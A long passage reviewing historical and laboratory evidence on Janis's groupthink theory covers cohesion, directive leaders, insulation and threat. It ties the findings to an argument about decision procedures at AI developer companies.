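This gives the critic's book 10/12, or about 0.83, which is close to the ideal, and the admirer's book 3/12, or 0.25. The scores are relative because the fixed piles record which statements fit a group best, not how strongly they fit. A mildly conformist committee and a severely conformist one could therefore produce the same sort.

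Tetlock and his colleagues compared each case with an ideal groupthink profile and with ideal profiles for several other kinds of defective decision making and several kinds of vigilant decision making. The additional profiles were sensible because, with only a groupthink profile and a vigilant one to choose from, every badly run group would have tended to match groupthink, whatever had gone wrong in it.

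Coders scored ten decisions. Seven were the ones Janis had analyzed, including the Watergate cover-up, the only domestic matter in the set. He had named the other three as likely candidates for groupthink but had not studied them closely.

| Decision | Janis's view | Q-sort result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Groupthink | Groupthink |
| Invasion of North Korea, 1950 | Groupthink | Groupthink |
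| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Groupthink | Groupthink |
| Escalation in Vietnam, 1964–67 | Groupthink | Groupthink |
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | Groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | Vigilant | Vigilant |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Vigilant | Vigilant |
| British appeasement of Nazi Germany, 1938–39 | Candidate | Groupthink |
| Rescue of the *Mayaguez* crew, 1975 | Candidate | Not groupthink |
| Attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, 1980 | Candidate | Not groupthink |

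Seven matches out of seven is weaker support than it looks. The coders scored each group as their sources described it, and Janis had also worked from published accounts. Anyone who writes about the Bay of Pigs is likely to use Schlesinger's memoir, on which Janis relied heavily, and anyone who wrote after 1972 may have read Janis. A coder who reports such books faithfully will reproduce his verdict even where it is wrong, just as a coder scoring the ferry critic's book will get 0.83 whatever happened in the boardroom. The Q-sort can show that Janis read the literature fairly, but it cannot correct an error that the sources share.

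The three candidates make a better test because Janis had not built his theory on them. Only one of the three fitted. Janis had predicted only that careful analysis would find clear symptoms in "a substantial percentage" of such cases. The two misses do count in the method's favor, because both were rescues that went badly, and coders who read groupthink into every failure would have found it there.

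### Which links in the chain held

Tetlock and his colleagues also used their data to test Janis's causal sequence with path analysis. In this method, the analyst draws the theory as boxes joined by arrows, and a computer program (in their case LISREL) estimates how strongly each box predicts the next while holding the other causes constant.

The data supported most of the later links in the groupthink model. Esser reports that structural and procedural faults strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which strongly predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which strongly predicted the decision defects. Cohesion and the stressful situation predicted concurrence-seeking only weakly. Tetlock and his colleagues proposed a simpler model that leaves both out.

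The simpler model would be an odd theory of groupthink, since Janis thought cohesion was central. It would also change the argument about AI developers. The first premise of that argument has three conditions (cohesion, insulation and external threat), and only insulation is a fault of structure or procedure. If the simpler model is right, a company whose chief executive announces the answer at the start of the meeting, and whose board never hears an outside critic, would be at risk even in a year without external threats, and a rival's new AI model would not add much to the danger.

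There are reasons to be cautious about the strong arrows. There were only ten decisions, and two books about the same decision are not independent evidence. The coders also scored every box from the same accounts. An author who thinks a group behaved foolishly will tend to describe a domineering leader, silenced doubters and a careless search for information, so these will correlate even if none of them caused the others. Aldag and Fuller add that part of the link is a matter of definition. A group whose leader promotes his own view and closes off discussion will almost automatically survey the alternatives incompletely.

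The weak arrows have a different problem, which Clark McCauley, a psychologist, had exposed three years earlier.

### Eight decisions with no contrast in threat

In 1989, McCauley went back to Janis's descriptions and split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. In the first, Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that the Soviet missiles called for a tough military response, and McCauley thought this looked like groupthink. In the second, they weighed the possible forms of that response, using the careful process Janis admired, and settled on a naval blockade. Adding the Marshall Plan and Janis's five failures gave McCauley eight decisions, and he checked each for eight antecedents of groupthink.

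Cohesion and external threat were high in all eight decisions, so neither can explain why some went well and others badly. These cases also cannot show whether either factor makes bad decisions more likely.

The other six antecedents did vary. Esser's and Aldag and Fuller's accounts together give the following counts.

| Decision | Verdict | Antecedents present, out of the six that varied | How members went along |
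|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | 6 | Persuaded |
| Vietnam | Groupthink | 4 | In public only |
| Missile crisis: military response | Groupthink | 4 | Persuaded |
| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink | 3 | In public only |
| North Korea | Groupthink | 3 | Persuaded |
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 1 | Persuaded |
| Missile crisis: blockade | Vigilant | 3 | – |
| Marshall Plan | Vigilant | 2 | – |

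The six groupthink decisions had 21 of a possible 36 antecedents (58%), and the two vigilant ones had 5 of 12 (42%). Without Watergate, the groupthink figure falls to 15 of 30 (50%). If groupthink simply grew with the number of antecedents, Pearl Harbor should have shown the least of it among the eight decisions. McCauley concluded that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes his own solution, and members of similar background and outlook. Janis classed all three as structural faults, so McCauley's conclusion broadly agrees with the path analysis.

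McCauley's finding does not show that cohesion and threat are harmless. Janis never thought cohesion was sufficient for groupthink, so he would have expected this result, in which all eight groups were cohesive and six showed groupthink. The sample has no loosely knit group, or group deciding in calm conditions, for comparison. Tetlock and his colleagues probably faced some of the same difficulty, because seven of their ten decisions came from Janis's cases. The weak links from cohesion and threat in their model could mean that these conditions do little harm, or that the decisions varied too little in either for the analysis to detect an effect.

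The best comparison in McCauley's set is within the missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers faced the same threat throughout, and within days they had both reached a hasty agreement and deliberated carefully. Groups under high threat can evidently do either, which is consistent with Janis's condition that the group must also have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

### Going along in public and being persuaded

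McCauley focused on how members go along with a group. He distinguished compliance, in which members agree in public but remain unconvinced, from internalization, in which they come to accept the group's view. The ferry company's operations director, who is worried about the gearbox but looks at his notes, is complying. A colleague who has decided that every gearbox vibrates a little has internalized the plan.

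Janis expected internalization, and McCauley found it in four of the six groupthink decisions, all but the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. He saw no sign of compliance in the two vigilant decisions, and he concluded that cohesion can lead to either internalization or compliance. He also thought compliance might be more likely when group members differ. That is plausible, since people with different training are harder to persuade, but a group can still make them feel awkward about objecting.

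A private channel for doubts suits a group whose members are going along despite their doubts, but it does little for one whose members have all persuaded themselves. In that case, doubt has to come from outside or from the same people at an earlier date, which is the strongest psychological reason these case studies offer for an advance commitment. But the persuaded people still have to judge whether the rule's condition has been met, and they will be inclined to find that it has not.

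It is hard to know how common each pattern is. McCauley's counts depend on Janis's narratives, which can include private doubts only if somebody wrote them down or admitted to them later. After a failure, people have a motive to remember that they were never convinced. Schlesinger's memo of April 5 confirms that he had doubts at the time, but not that others did. Participants in a success have no such reason to mention old doubts, so there may have been compliance in the Marshall Plan too that nobody recorded.

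### From a bad process to a bad result

The third premise of the argument requires that badly run groups get worse results, and none of this shows that they do. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested that link on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each case for the seven decision defects, and outside experts rated its outcome for US vital interests and for the level of international conflict. Cases with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

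This result bears only on the last link of the chain. A president's team might gather information badly because its members were exhausted or two departments were feuding, and the correlation would look the same without any groupthink.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, raised a more damaging objection. He re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19 cases, and argued that new evidence showed the sources used by Herek and his coauthors to be incomplete. He also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same volume with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If the sources for the best-documented case left out something important, the sources for the other 18 may well have done the same.

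Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, two political scientists, then spent more than a decade extending this work. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), they built on the study of the 19 crises and examined what had led to the errors in handling information. Five conditions predicted the errors: a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. The last three are broad headings for Janis's eight symptoms. Janis had treated these as effects of the drive for agreement, but here they appear among the causes of bad decisions. Similarity among members and a recent failure did not predict the errors. The finding on similarity contradicts McCauley's and rests on more cases, though 19 is still a small number.

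*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow 2002) covers 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, a period that does not overlap with the earlier one. Twenty-one foreign-policy experts scored the outcomes. As in the earlier cases, process was linked to results: the group's structure and its handling of information were both significantly related to the outcomes. Situational factors such as stress and shortage of time made very little difference, either to the outcomes or to how well the group handled information, and stress had also predicted little in the earlier cases. These findings weigh against the objection that hard situations, such as sudden crises, explain the link by both spoiling the discussion and leading to bad results.

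Their book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), covers 39 decisions by nine administrations. Schafer and Crichlow chose major decisions, regardless of how well the president's team had handled them or how they had turned out. This corrects a large flaw in Janis's method. Some of the decisions, such as President George W. Bush's 2002 tariffs on imported steel, were not crises. Each fault had a written definition. "Poor information search", for instance, applied whenever a group failed to pursue available information that it needed to judge its options, whether out of arrogance, ignorance, misplaced deference or a deliberate choice not to ask. Each decision's score was the sum of its faults, and many decisions fell between good and bad.

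Schafer and Crichlow are sympathetic to Janis but do not claim to have measured groupthink alone, since a group can decide badly without it. Their evidence therefore supports the third premise in a general form, that a poor process, whatever its cause, raises the chance of a poor outcome. They also stress that leaders control the design of their own group, though not the opponent, and that choices about staffing and structure shape an administration's decisions before any particular issue comes up. An AI developer could take from this that it is worth setting procedures early, such as who has to be heard, what information the company has to seek, and who chairs the meeting. None of these studies measured whether it helps to settle the decision itself in advance.

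### Two careful decisions that went badly

The two rescues in Tetlock's set show that a careful decision process can still end badly. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford sent marines to recover it and its crew. Forty-one US servicemen died in the operation, about as many as there were sailors to rescue, and the Cambodians released the crew while the fighting was still going on. In April 1980 President Carter sent a force to free the Americans held hostage in Tehran. The mission failed in the Iranian desert, and eight servicemen died. Tetlock and his colleagues found many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink in both decisions.

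The Iranian operation even had a stopping rule, which required at least six working helicopters at the desert rendezvous. When only five were left, the force's commander recommended turning back, and Carter agreed. The deaths came afterward, when a helicopter struck a transport plane as the force prepared to leave. Anyone on the spot could count the helicopters, and the people in charge obeyed the rule under great pressure. The rule could not make the plan a good one, but it probably prevented something worse in Tehran.

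Smith's 1984 case study reached the opposite conclusion about Carter's team, finding all eight symptoms of groupthink in the same rescue decision. Esser prefers the Q-sort verdict because Smith's analysis was more casual and did not consider the antecedents or the decision defects. The disagreement is partly due to the theory itself. Turner and Pratkanis observe that it gives researchers little guidance, and sometimes conflicting guidance, on how to code historical material.

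### What the coders already knew

The most serious weakness of all this scoring is hindsight. Schafer and Crichlow kept their outcome raters from knowing the hypotheses, but they judged the quality of each decision process themselves, from memoirs, journalism and histories. They almost certainly knew how the Iraq war and the funding of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua had turned out, and so did most of the writers they read. That knowledge may explain some of the correlation between faults in the process and bad outcomes, and blinding the outcome raters does not remove it. Better definitions help only a little, because a coder who strictly applies "poor information search" still depends on whether a writer thought the neglected information worth mentioning.

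Failures are probably also better documented than successes, because they lead to inquiries, leaks and self-justifying memoirs. If coders count a fault as absent whenever the sources do not report one, successful decisions will appear to have had fewer faults than they did.

A coder also has to decide who was in the group, which is disputed even for Watergate, the case that both Janis and Tetlock's team regarded as the best example of groupthink. Bertram Raven studied the relationships among twelve men around Nixon and found that they were not a close-knit group in the usual sense, though all were loyal to the president and badly wanted to belong. Janis replied that the group that made the cover-up decisions had only five members, Nixon and four aides, and that they got on well at the time. Cohesion is therefore low if the coder counts twelve members but high if the coder counts five.

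## Friends, strangers and directive leaders: the laboratory tests of cohesion

Experimenters can form some groups from friends and others from strangers, give them all the same problem, and record how they discuss it. They don't have to work out afterward who belonged to a group or how well its members got on, and memories of a famous failure can't bias the scores. But the groups are small and short-lived, and most of their members are students.

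In 1998 Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, some of which he had run himself. Seven examined cohesion, which Janis considered the most important antecedent.

### Flowers's school crisis

Matie Flowers published the earliest of the seven in 1977. According to Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), she gave groups of four undergraduates a case about an elite high school. It was short of money, some of its teachers were senile, more of its students came from poorer families, and its staff might go on strike. The undergraduates played school administrators and had to agree on what to do.

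Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers also trained some leaders to be open, letting members take part freely, and others to be directive, pressing for their own solution and a unanimous decision.

Each member received some facts about the school that nobody else in the group had. An observer could then count how many of these facts members shared in the discussion and how many they withheld. Esser recommends this kind of task because it gives an objective measure of self-censorship, which is otherwise hard to observe. Flowers also counted the solutions each group proposed and asked members whether they agreed with the decision and had felt free to speak.

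She expected the two conditions to work together, since Janis thought cohesion was dangerous mainly in combination with other faults. On this view, a directive leader should do some harm among strangers and much more among friends. The table below uses invented numbers for the average number of solutions a group proposes to show how that prediction differs from the pattern she found.

| Pattern | Group | Open leader | Directive leader | Solutions lost |
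|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Strangers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Predicted | Friends | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Found | Strangers | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Found | Friends | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Flowers found that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts. Friendship made no difference to either measure. She also found no statistical interaction, which means no evidence that the effect of a directive leader depended on whether the members were friends. She suggested revising Janis's theory to "eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

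Members of groups with directive leaders shared fewer facts, but they said they had felt just as free to express their opinions as members of the other groups. A company that asks its staff whether they feel able to speak up could get the same reassuring answer even if they are sharing less information.

### Later experiments

Other researchers kept the basic design but changed how they made a group cohesive or a leader directive. Three published experiments, by Courtright (1978), Fodor and Smith (1982) and Leana (1985), closely resemble Flowers's. *Effects of Cohesiveness and Problem-Solving Procedures on Group Decision Making* (Callaway and Esser, 1984) varied the guidance groups received on how to decide. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) measured conditions in existing teams instead of creating them. *Testing the Groupthink Model* (Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) looked at leaders and at members'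 readiness to conform. Two graduate theses are also part of this research, Kyle's *Groupthink in decision making* (1980) and Braasch's *Effects of Group Cohesiveness and Assigned Group Decision Rule* (1989).

| Study | Groups and task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Students in fours; school crisis | Friends or strangers; open or directive leader | Directive leaders: fewer solutions and facts. Cohesion: no effect |
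| Courtright | First-year students; how to recruit students to their university | Members told they were compatible or incompatible; instructions to argue, to cooperate, or neither | Least disagreement in cohesive groups told to cooperate. Quality of solutions: no effect |
| Kyle | 192 government and company staff in fours; immigration and capital punishment | Leadership style, cohesion and stress | Leadership style mattered most. No support for groupthink theory |
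| Fodor and Smith | Groups of five; business case | Prize for the best group, or none; leader with a high or low need for power | Power-seeking leaders: fewer facts and proposals, less moral concern. Prize: no effect |
| Callaway and Esser | Students; a horse-trading puzzle and a survival exercise | Members told they were compatible or incompatible; guidance on weighing options, or none | No effect until the researchers regrouped the data |
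| Leana | Students; whom a company should lay off | Classmates of 15 weeks or strangers; participative or directive leader | Directive leaders: fewer solutions. Strangers: fewer facts shared |
| Moorhead and Montanari | Business students' teams; competitive management simulation | Nothing; questionnaires measured cohesion, insulation and leadership | Mixed, with several links opposite to Janis's |
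| Braasch | Small groups; a scored task | Cohesion; four rules for reaching the decision | Some symptoms, such as an illusion of unanimity. Performance: no effect |
| Ahlfinger and Esser | Groups rating themselves on all eight symptoms | Leader promotes a solution or does not; members inclined to conform or not | Promoting leaders: more symptoms, fewer facts, faster decisions. Inclination to conform: no effect |

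Ahlfinger and Esser's experiment has the same design as one that Esser's 1998 review credits to Richardson (1994), and the results agree, so the two are probably the same study.

Cohesion had little effect in these experiments, and where it affected self-censorship, it reduced it. In Leana's study, the strangers withheld more facts than the students who had worked together for a term. Moorhead and Montanari's cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and discussed more alternatives. Turner and colleagues created cohesion in a different way and also found less self-censorship in the cohesive groups. Janis had accepted that security in a group can reduce self-censorship, but he expected a stronger pull toward agreement to outweigh this effect. The experiments show little sign of that pull.

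Reviewers disagree about what Moorhead and Montanari found on dissent. Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion had a positive effect on dissent, but Esser reports that cohesive teams discouraged it more. Esser describes the scale as measuring "discouragement of dissent", so Aldag and Fuller probably misread a high score as more dissent. If so, the result supports Janis.

Two of the other studies give Janis some support. Courtright's cohesive groups disagreed least when he told them that cooperation was necessary and time was short, which is close to the combination Janis described. But Courtright also told the cohesive groups that they should do well on the task and told the others not to worry about it, so the groups differed in what he expected of them as well as in how well they thought they would get on.

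Callaway and Esser at first found no effect of cohesion on anything they measured. They then sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they had felt. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without guidance tended to make the worst ones, disagreed little and were very confident, as Janis would have expected. But the researchers had not assigned members' feelings as they had the original conditions, so it is harder to tell whether cohesion caused the agreement or resulted from it. A discussion in which nobody objects may leave people feeling close. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who suspected that cohesion might be a consequence of groupthink rather than a cause.

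### Small experiments and a subtle prediction

Failing to find an effect is weak evidence if an experiment could hardly have detected it. What counts here is the number of groups, not people, and Janis's prediction concerned an interaction, which is harder to detect than a simple difference. Suppose a researcher spreads N groups evenly over four conditions, and scores within each condition have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of σ. The uncertainty in each estimate, its standard error, is then:

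effect of the leader: 2σ/√N

interaction of leader and cohesion: 4σ/√N

Kyle's 192 participants formed 48 groups, which gives standard errors of about 0.29σ for the effect of the leader and 0.58σ for its interaction with cohesion. An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.8σ for the leader and 1.6σ for the interaction. So if only cohesive groups with directive leaders did worse, their average would have to be lower than about 95% of the scores in the other conditions for the experiment to detect the interaction reliably. It could easily miss a weaker form of groupthink.

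Meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, reduces this problem. Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. But more cohesive groups made worse decisions when the leader was directive, as Janis predicted. Cohesion also did more harm in larger groups and when it consisted of personal liking rather than commitment to the task or pride in the group.

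These results are the best laboratory support for Janis's view of cohesion, but Mullen and colleagues had only nine studies. One or two unusual experiments could produce this pattern, and studies that used friends may also have differed from the rest in their tasks or measures. If the pattern is real, a leadership team's risk of groupthink depends partly on what holds the team together. Old friends who run a company with a domineering chief executive would be at more risk than people who joined because they believed in its work. The risk might also be greater in a full board than in the groups of four or five studied by Flowers and by Fodor and Smith.

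A later role-playing experiment by Won-Woo Park tested more of Janis's model, checking 23 of its predicted relationships. According to Aldag, two held, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and the rest were not significant. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct", which Aldag thinks is far too kind. In 2022, Aldag also wrote that the shortage of research on groupthink had become more apparent since the 1990s.

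### Almost no tests of insulation

Insulation is one of the three conditions in the argument about AI developers, and McCauley found it among the best predictors in Janis's own cases. But Moorhead and Montanari's was the only laboratory study Esser reviewed that examined it. Their more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis would expect. Contrary to his theory, these teams also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often.

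Moorhead and Montanari measured isolation rather than imposing it. They gave questionnaires to members of competing teams and estimated the links by path analysis, so a team that was already doing badly might have reported feeling cut off. None of the eleven studies let half the groups consult an outside critic and kept the other half apart, though this would be easy to do. The case for hearing outsiders therefore depends mostly on historical decisions and how researchers coded them.

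### Why directive leaders matter

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Flowers, Fodor and Smith, Leana, and Ahlfinger and Esser all found that groups with directive or power-seeking leaders discussed fewer facts or considered fewer options. Kyle found that leadership style was the main influence on the groups' atmosphere and the quality of their decision making. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, teams whose leaders promoted a solution discouraged dissent more and felt more certain of their own morality, but they also discussed more alternatives.

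Aldag and Fuller's warning that such links are partly a matter of definition applies here too, but some of the findings are harder to explain that way. Fodor and Smith chose their leaders by a personality score for the need for power instead of training them to be directive, and the groups led by high scorers still shared fewer facts. Flowers and Leana gave facts to individual members, and how many of those facts came up in discussion is a better test than the number of solutions, because a leader can recommend an answer and still hear what everyone knows.

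Leana also found that groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of the other groups agreed with their own group's solution. In McCauley's terms, this is compliance rather than internalization, so a private vote might reveal some of their doubts.

Formal authority did not have the same effect. In two of Braasch's conditions, one member decided for the whole group. He intended these "dictators" to resemble Janis's directive leader, but they did not behave like one. Those who had performed worst at the task used the information that better performers gave them. A chief executive who makes the final decision may therefore do less damage than one who announces the answer at the start. Company rules usually specify who decides, and they could also require that person to speak last.

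There is much less evidence that directive leaders cause worse decisions than that they cause less thorough discussions. Flowers did not measure decision quality. Turner and colleagues reviewed six experiments that had combined several of Janis's antecedents and concluded that none showed the combination making decisions worse. Their review did not include Kyle's thesis, in which experts on immigration and law rated the solutions.

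### Friendship, loyalty and shared identity

Defenders of Janis can reply that experimenters never created the kind of cohesion he meant, which Turner and colleagues describe as the wish to stay in a pleasant or prestigious group. Courtright told people who had just met that they would probably like one another, and Fodor and Smith offered a prize, but neither is much like belonging to the president's inner circle.

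The historical cases suggest other meanings of cohesion, such as the loyalty and desire to belong that Raven saw in Nixon's aides. The political scientist Paul 't Hart studied the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. He argued that strong ties to the leader can replace team spirit, so that people do what they think the leader wants before he asks. Such a group could score low on mutual liking and still suppress doubt.

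Turner and colleagues argued that cohesion begins when people see one another as members of a group rather than as individuals. They asked members of some groups to talk about what they had in common and to wear a group label, and a separate experiment confirmed that this made them more cohesive. These groups were more confident in their decisions and thought them less risky, much as Janis predicted. But they reported less self-censorship, as did the cohesive groups of classmates in Leana's study, and their decisions were poor only when the experimenters also put them under threat.

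So a better manipulation changed some of the results, but it did not make cohesion harmful by itself. Turner and colleagues think the missing factor is a shared identity, whereas the meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found the most harm where cohesion meant personal liking and less where it meant pride in the group. Both could be right if identity does harm only under threat. Otherwise, one of them is probably wrong about which kind of cohesion is harmful.

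### When loyal members speak up

The social psychologist Dominic Packer has studied when attachment to a group leads people to challenge it, a question the friends-and-strangers experiments did not address. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), he distinguished dissent, in which members challenge a norm to change it, from disengagement, in which they distance themselves from the group. He predicted that people who identify strongly with a group will usually follow its norms but will challenge one they believe is harming the group. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reported four studies that support this prediction.

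Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, combined data from one of those studies with data from a similar experiment. The 145 participants, all students at the University of Toronto, rated how strongly they identified with the university. Packer then told them either that 84% of their fellow students took a relatively positive view of plagiarism or that 84% wanted to limit free speech on campus. In one condition, students wrote about how this attitude could harm the student body as a whole, and in the other, about how it could harm individual students. Finally, they rated how willing they were to object in public, for instance by giving a speech or writing to the student newspaper.

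Students who identified more strongly with their group were more willing to dissent, but only if they had thought about harm to the whole group. Among those students, each extra point of identification on a six-point scale was associated with about 0.31 of a point more willingness to object. Among students who had thought about harm to individuals, the figure was −0.15, which was not significantly different from zero.

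This setting is quite different from a boardroom because a university has thousands of members, the students only said what they would be willing to do, and no leader was waiting for an answer. Status may also matter. According to *Voices of Loyal Members* (2025), a paper on employees who speak up at work, people who identify strongly with an organization are likely to hold higher positions in it, which gives them more confidence.

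Still, Packer's result helps to explain why cohesion can have opposite effects. In the ferry company, loyalty might keep the finance director quiet if she thinks of the gearbox as a risk to a few passengers, but it might make her speak if she sees that a breakdown would ruin the firm. Packer did not test harm to outsiders, the harm that most worries critics of AI developers. A public advance commitment might help, because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Loyal executives would then have a reason to object for the company's sake, even if they thought little about the people at risk.

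### Tasks without consequences

Participants in Flowers's experiment did not have to live with their decision about the school. Turner and colleagues complain that most of the laboratory tasks described a crisis but had few personal consequences for the people discussing it. Aldag and Fuller add that the published experiments used only students, never military strategists, managers or politicians. The experiments also leave out the power struggles and history of real groups. Janis seems to have given them little weight, since his 1989 book cited none of them.

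Kyle's study partly addresses this objection. His participants worked for government and corporate organizations, and he tried to put them under stress. Leadership still mattered most, and the results did not support groupthink theory. However, no one's job depended on what they recommended about capital punishment, and Kyle judged that he had succeeded only moderately in creating the intended conditions.

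The objection weakens the evidence on cohesion more than the evidence on leaders. People who will part in an hour have little reason to fear spoiling a valued friendship or losing a place in a powerful circle, so the experiments may have missed what cohesion does when membership matters. A directive leader in the laboratory has almost no power, since they cannot promote or dismiss anyone. If people withhold facts even under such a leader, they have more reason to do so under one who controls their careers. This is an inference, though, and real colleagues may also learn how to get bad news to a difficult boss.

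The tasks were also a weakness, because researchers can show that groupthink spoils decisions only if a task allows both good and bad ones. Callaway and Esser's horse-trading puzzle had a single right answer that quickly became obvious. Their other task asked groups to rank items saved from a burning ship by their usefulness for survival. The results could be compared with an expert ranking, but members did not have to come up with solutions of their own. Esser would prefer problems that require this, but judges then have to rate the solutions, and the judges in Courtright's study agreed only moderately.

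### Symptoms in ordinary groups

In 2005 the social psychologist Robert Baron offered a different explanation for the weak results. He thought Janis was right about the symptoms but wrong to tie them to a rare combination of conditions, because ordinary groups also silence doubt, overrate themselves and settle too early. If strangers in a laboratory already do these things, friends have little room to do them more, and a comparison of the two will show little difference.

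This would account for many of the missing effects, but not for the results on leaders. In Flowers's and Leana's experiments, directive leaders reduced the number of solutions, so the groups with open leaders were not at the bottom of the scale. It also cannot explain why Leana's strangers withheld more than the classmates did. It better explains symptoms such as the illusion of unanimity, which Braasch's groups showed with no difference in performance between the conditions.

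Poor measurement could also hide a contrast. Most of Janis's symptoms are private thoughts, which an observer cannot count. Esser reports that the Groupthink Index, a questionnaire with five items for each symptom, has reliabilities (how far the items agree with one another, normally from 0 to 1) of only 0.02 to 0.46 for the separate symptoms. When Esser analyzed the answers of 284 people, he found three factors underlying the eight symptoms, and Moorhead and Montanari's questionnaire produced four. Several of the symptoms may therefore be the same thing under different names.

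Strangers sometimes reward disagreement. *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* (Mellody, 2025) examines a Reddit forum whose users judge which party behaved badly in a quarrel. When the consensus was very weak, dissenting comments scored about 14% lower than agreeing ones. At an average level of consensus, they scored about 28% higher, and when the consensus was very strong, there was no significant difference. These users have no leader and nothing to lose, so the study doesn't test groupthink, but it suggests that how much a group values dissent can change during a single decision.

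Baron thought three conditions were enough to produce the symptoms of groupthink: members identify with the group, the group has a clear norm, and members doubt that they could find a good answer alone. None of these requires close friendship or a crisis. If he is right, the case for binding AI developers in advance doesn't depend on their leadership teams being unusually close-knit, because the danger exists in most meetings where people are unsure of themselves. But the case is also less specific to AI developers, since the same reasoning would apply to a hospital board or a school, and to the meeting in which the company writes its safety rules.

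## Groups under threat: the videotape experiments

Baron's three conditions leave out external threat, which Janis thought especially dangerous. Earlier laboratory groups had mostly faced hypothetical threats. In 1992 Turner and colleagues published three experiments in which groups had something of their own to lose. They also varied threat and cohesion separately, which no published experiment had done, so they could measure the effect of each.

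### Joe and the instrument panels

For the first experiment, the researchers divided 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three. Each group acted as a team of staff analysts and discussed a case that the psychologist Norman Maier had published in 1952. In the case, workers on an assembly line make instrument panels for cars, and their output has fallen below standard. Work keeps piling up in front of Joe, an aging man with limited abilities. The case materials rule out some remedies, such as hiring more workers.

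Maier graded solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scores 1 because it contradicts the case. Taking Joe off the line scores 3, and most groups drift toward this answer unless someone encourages them to look further. Promoting Joe scores 4. The best solution, at 7, is to rotate the workers every hour so that work never piles up at one station. This range was one reason for choosing the case. The groups had no directive leader, so the obvious answer also stood in for the leader's favored plan in Janis's model.

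Half the conditions included a threat. A video camera stood in the room, and the experimenter said that tapes of groups that functioned badly would be used in training classes on campus and in companies. The experimenter added that the task suited this purpose because it showed that people who think they make good decisions may not. The other groups saw no camera and were told they were trying out a new case.

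To create cohesion, the researchers gave the members of some groups name tags with a shared label, such as Barracuda or Rattler, and five minutes to list what they had in common. The other groups got no label and spent the five minutes listing their differences, which discouraged cohesion, so they were not a neutral comparison.

### Three predictions and four averages

Janis's theory does not specify what should happen when only some of its antecedents are present. Turner and colleagues derived predictions from strict, additive and liberal readings of the theory. Under the strict reading, groups make bad decisions only when threat and cohesion occur together, while under the additive reading each does some harm. The table compares these predictions with the average scores.

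| Condition | Strict reading | Additive reading | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and cohesion | Poor | Worst | 2.39 |
| Threat alone | Sound | In between | 3.87 |
| Cohesion alone | Sound | In between | 3.40 |
| Neither | Sound | Best | 2.32 |

The additive reading fails because the groups it expected to do best had the lowest average. The strict reading is right about three of the four conditions but wrong about the groups with neither factor. A defender could say that groupthink is only one way to reach a bad decision and that these groups did badly for another reason. Janis had suggested that members of a loosely knit group in calm circumstances tend to bargain for their own preferences and reach poor compromises. The experiment also omitted several of his antecedents of groupthink, including a directive leader, so it could not fully test the strict reading.

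The liberal reading lets the effect of each condition depend on its setting. The researchers reasoned that cohesive groups are better at reaching their goals, and the goal in a laboratory is usually to do well, so cohesion alone should help. Threat alone should make people try harder. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat should do worse, and so should groups with both if Janis was right. The results matched all these predictions, but some of that success is weak evidence for the liberal reading. It relies on other research to predict the results in three of the conditions, and it could have accommodated several other patterns.

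Threat raised the average by 1.55 points in groups without a shared label and lowered it by 1.01 points in groups with one. This is an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two effects:

(2.39 − 3.40) − (3.87 − 2.32) = −2.56

An interaction this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. But when each factor is averaged over the other, threat and cohesion both seem to have almost no effect (3.13 with threat and 2.86 without; 2.90 with cohesion and 3.10 without). A researcher who varied only one of them might well conclude that it did not matter. That could explain some of the earlier failures to find an effect of cohesion, and perhaps why threat did not separate good from bad decisions in the historical cases.

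The evidence is weaker for the comparison that matters most for Janis than for the interaction. He claimed that threat harms cohesive groups, and here such groups scored 1.01 points lower under threat than without it. The published test implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points within each condition, so the difference between two conditions of some 15 groups each has a standard error of about 0.6. The gap is suggestive but was not statistically significant. Only the groups with threat alone did significantly better than the two poor conditions.

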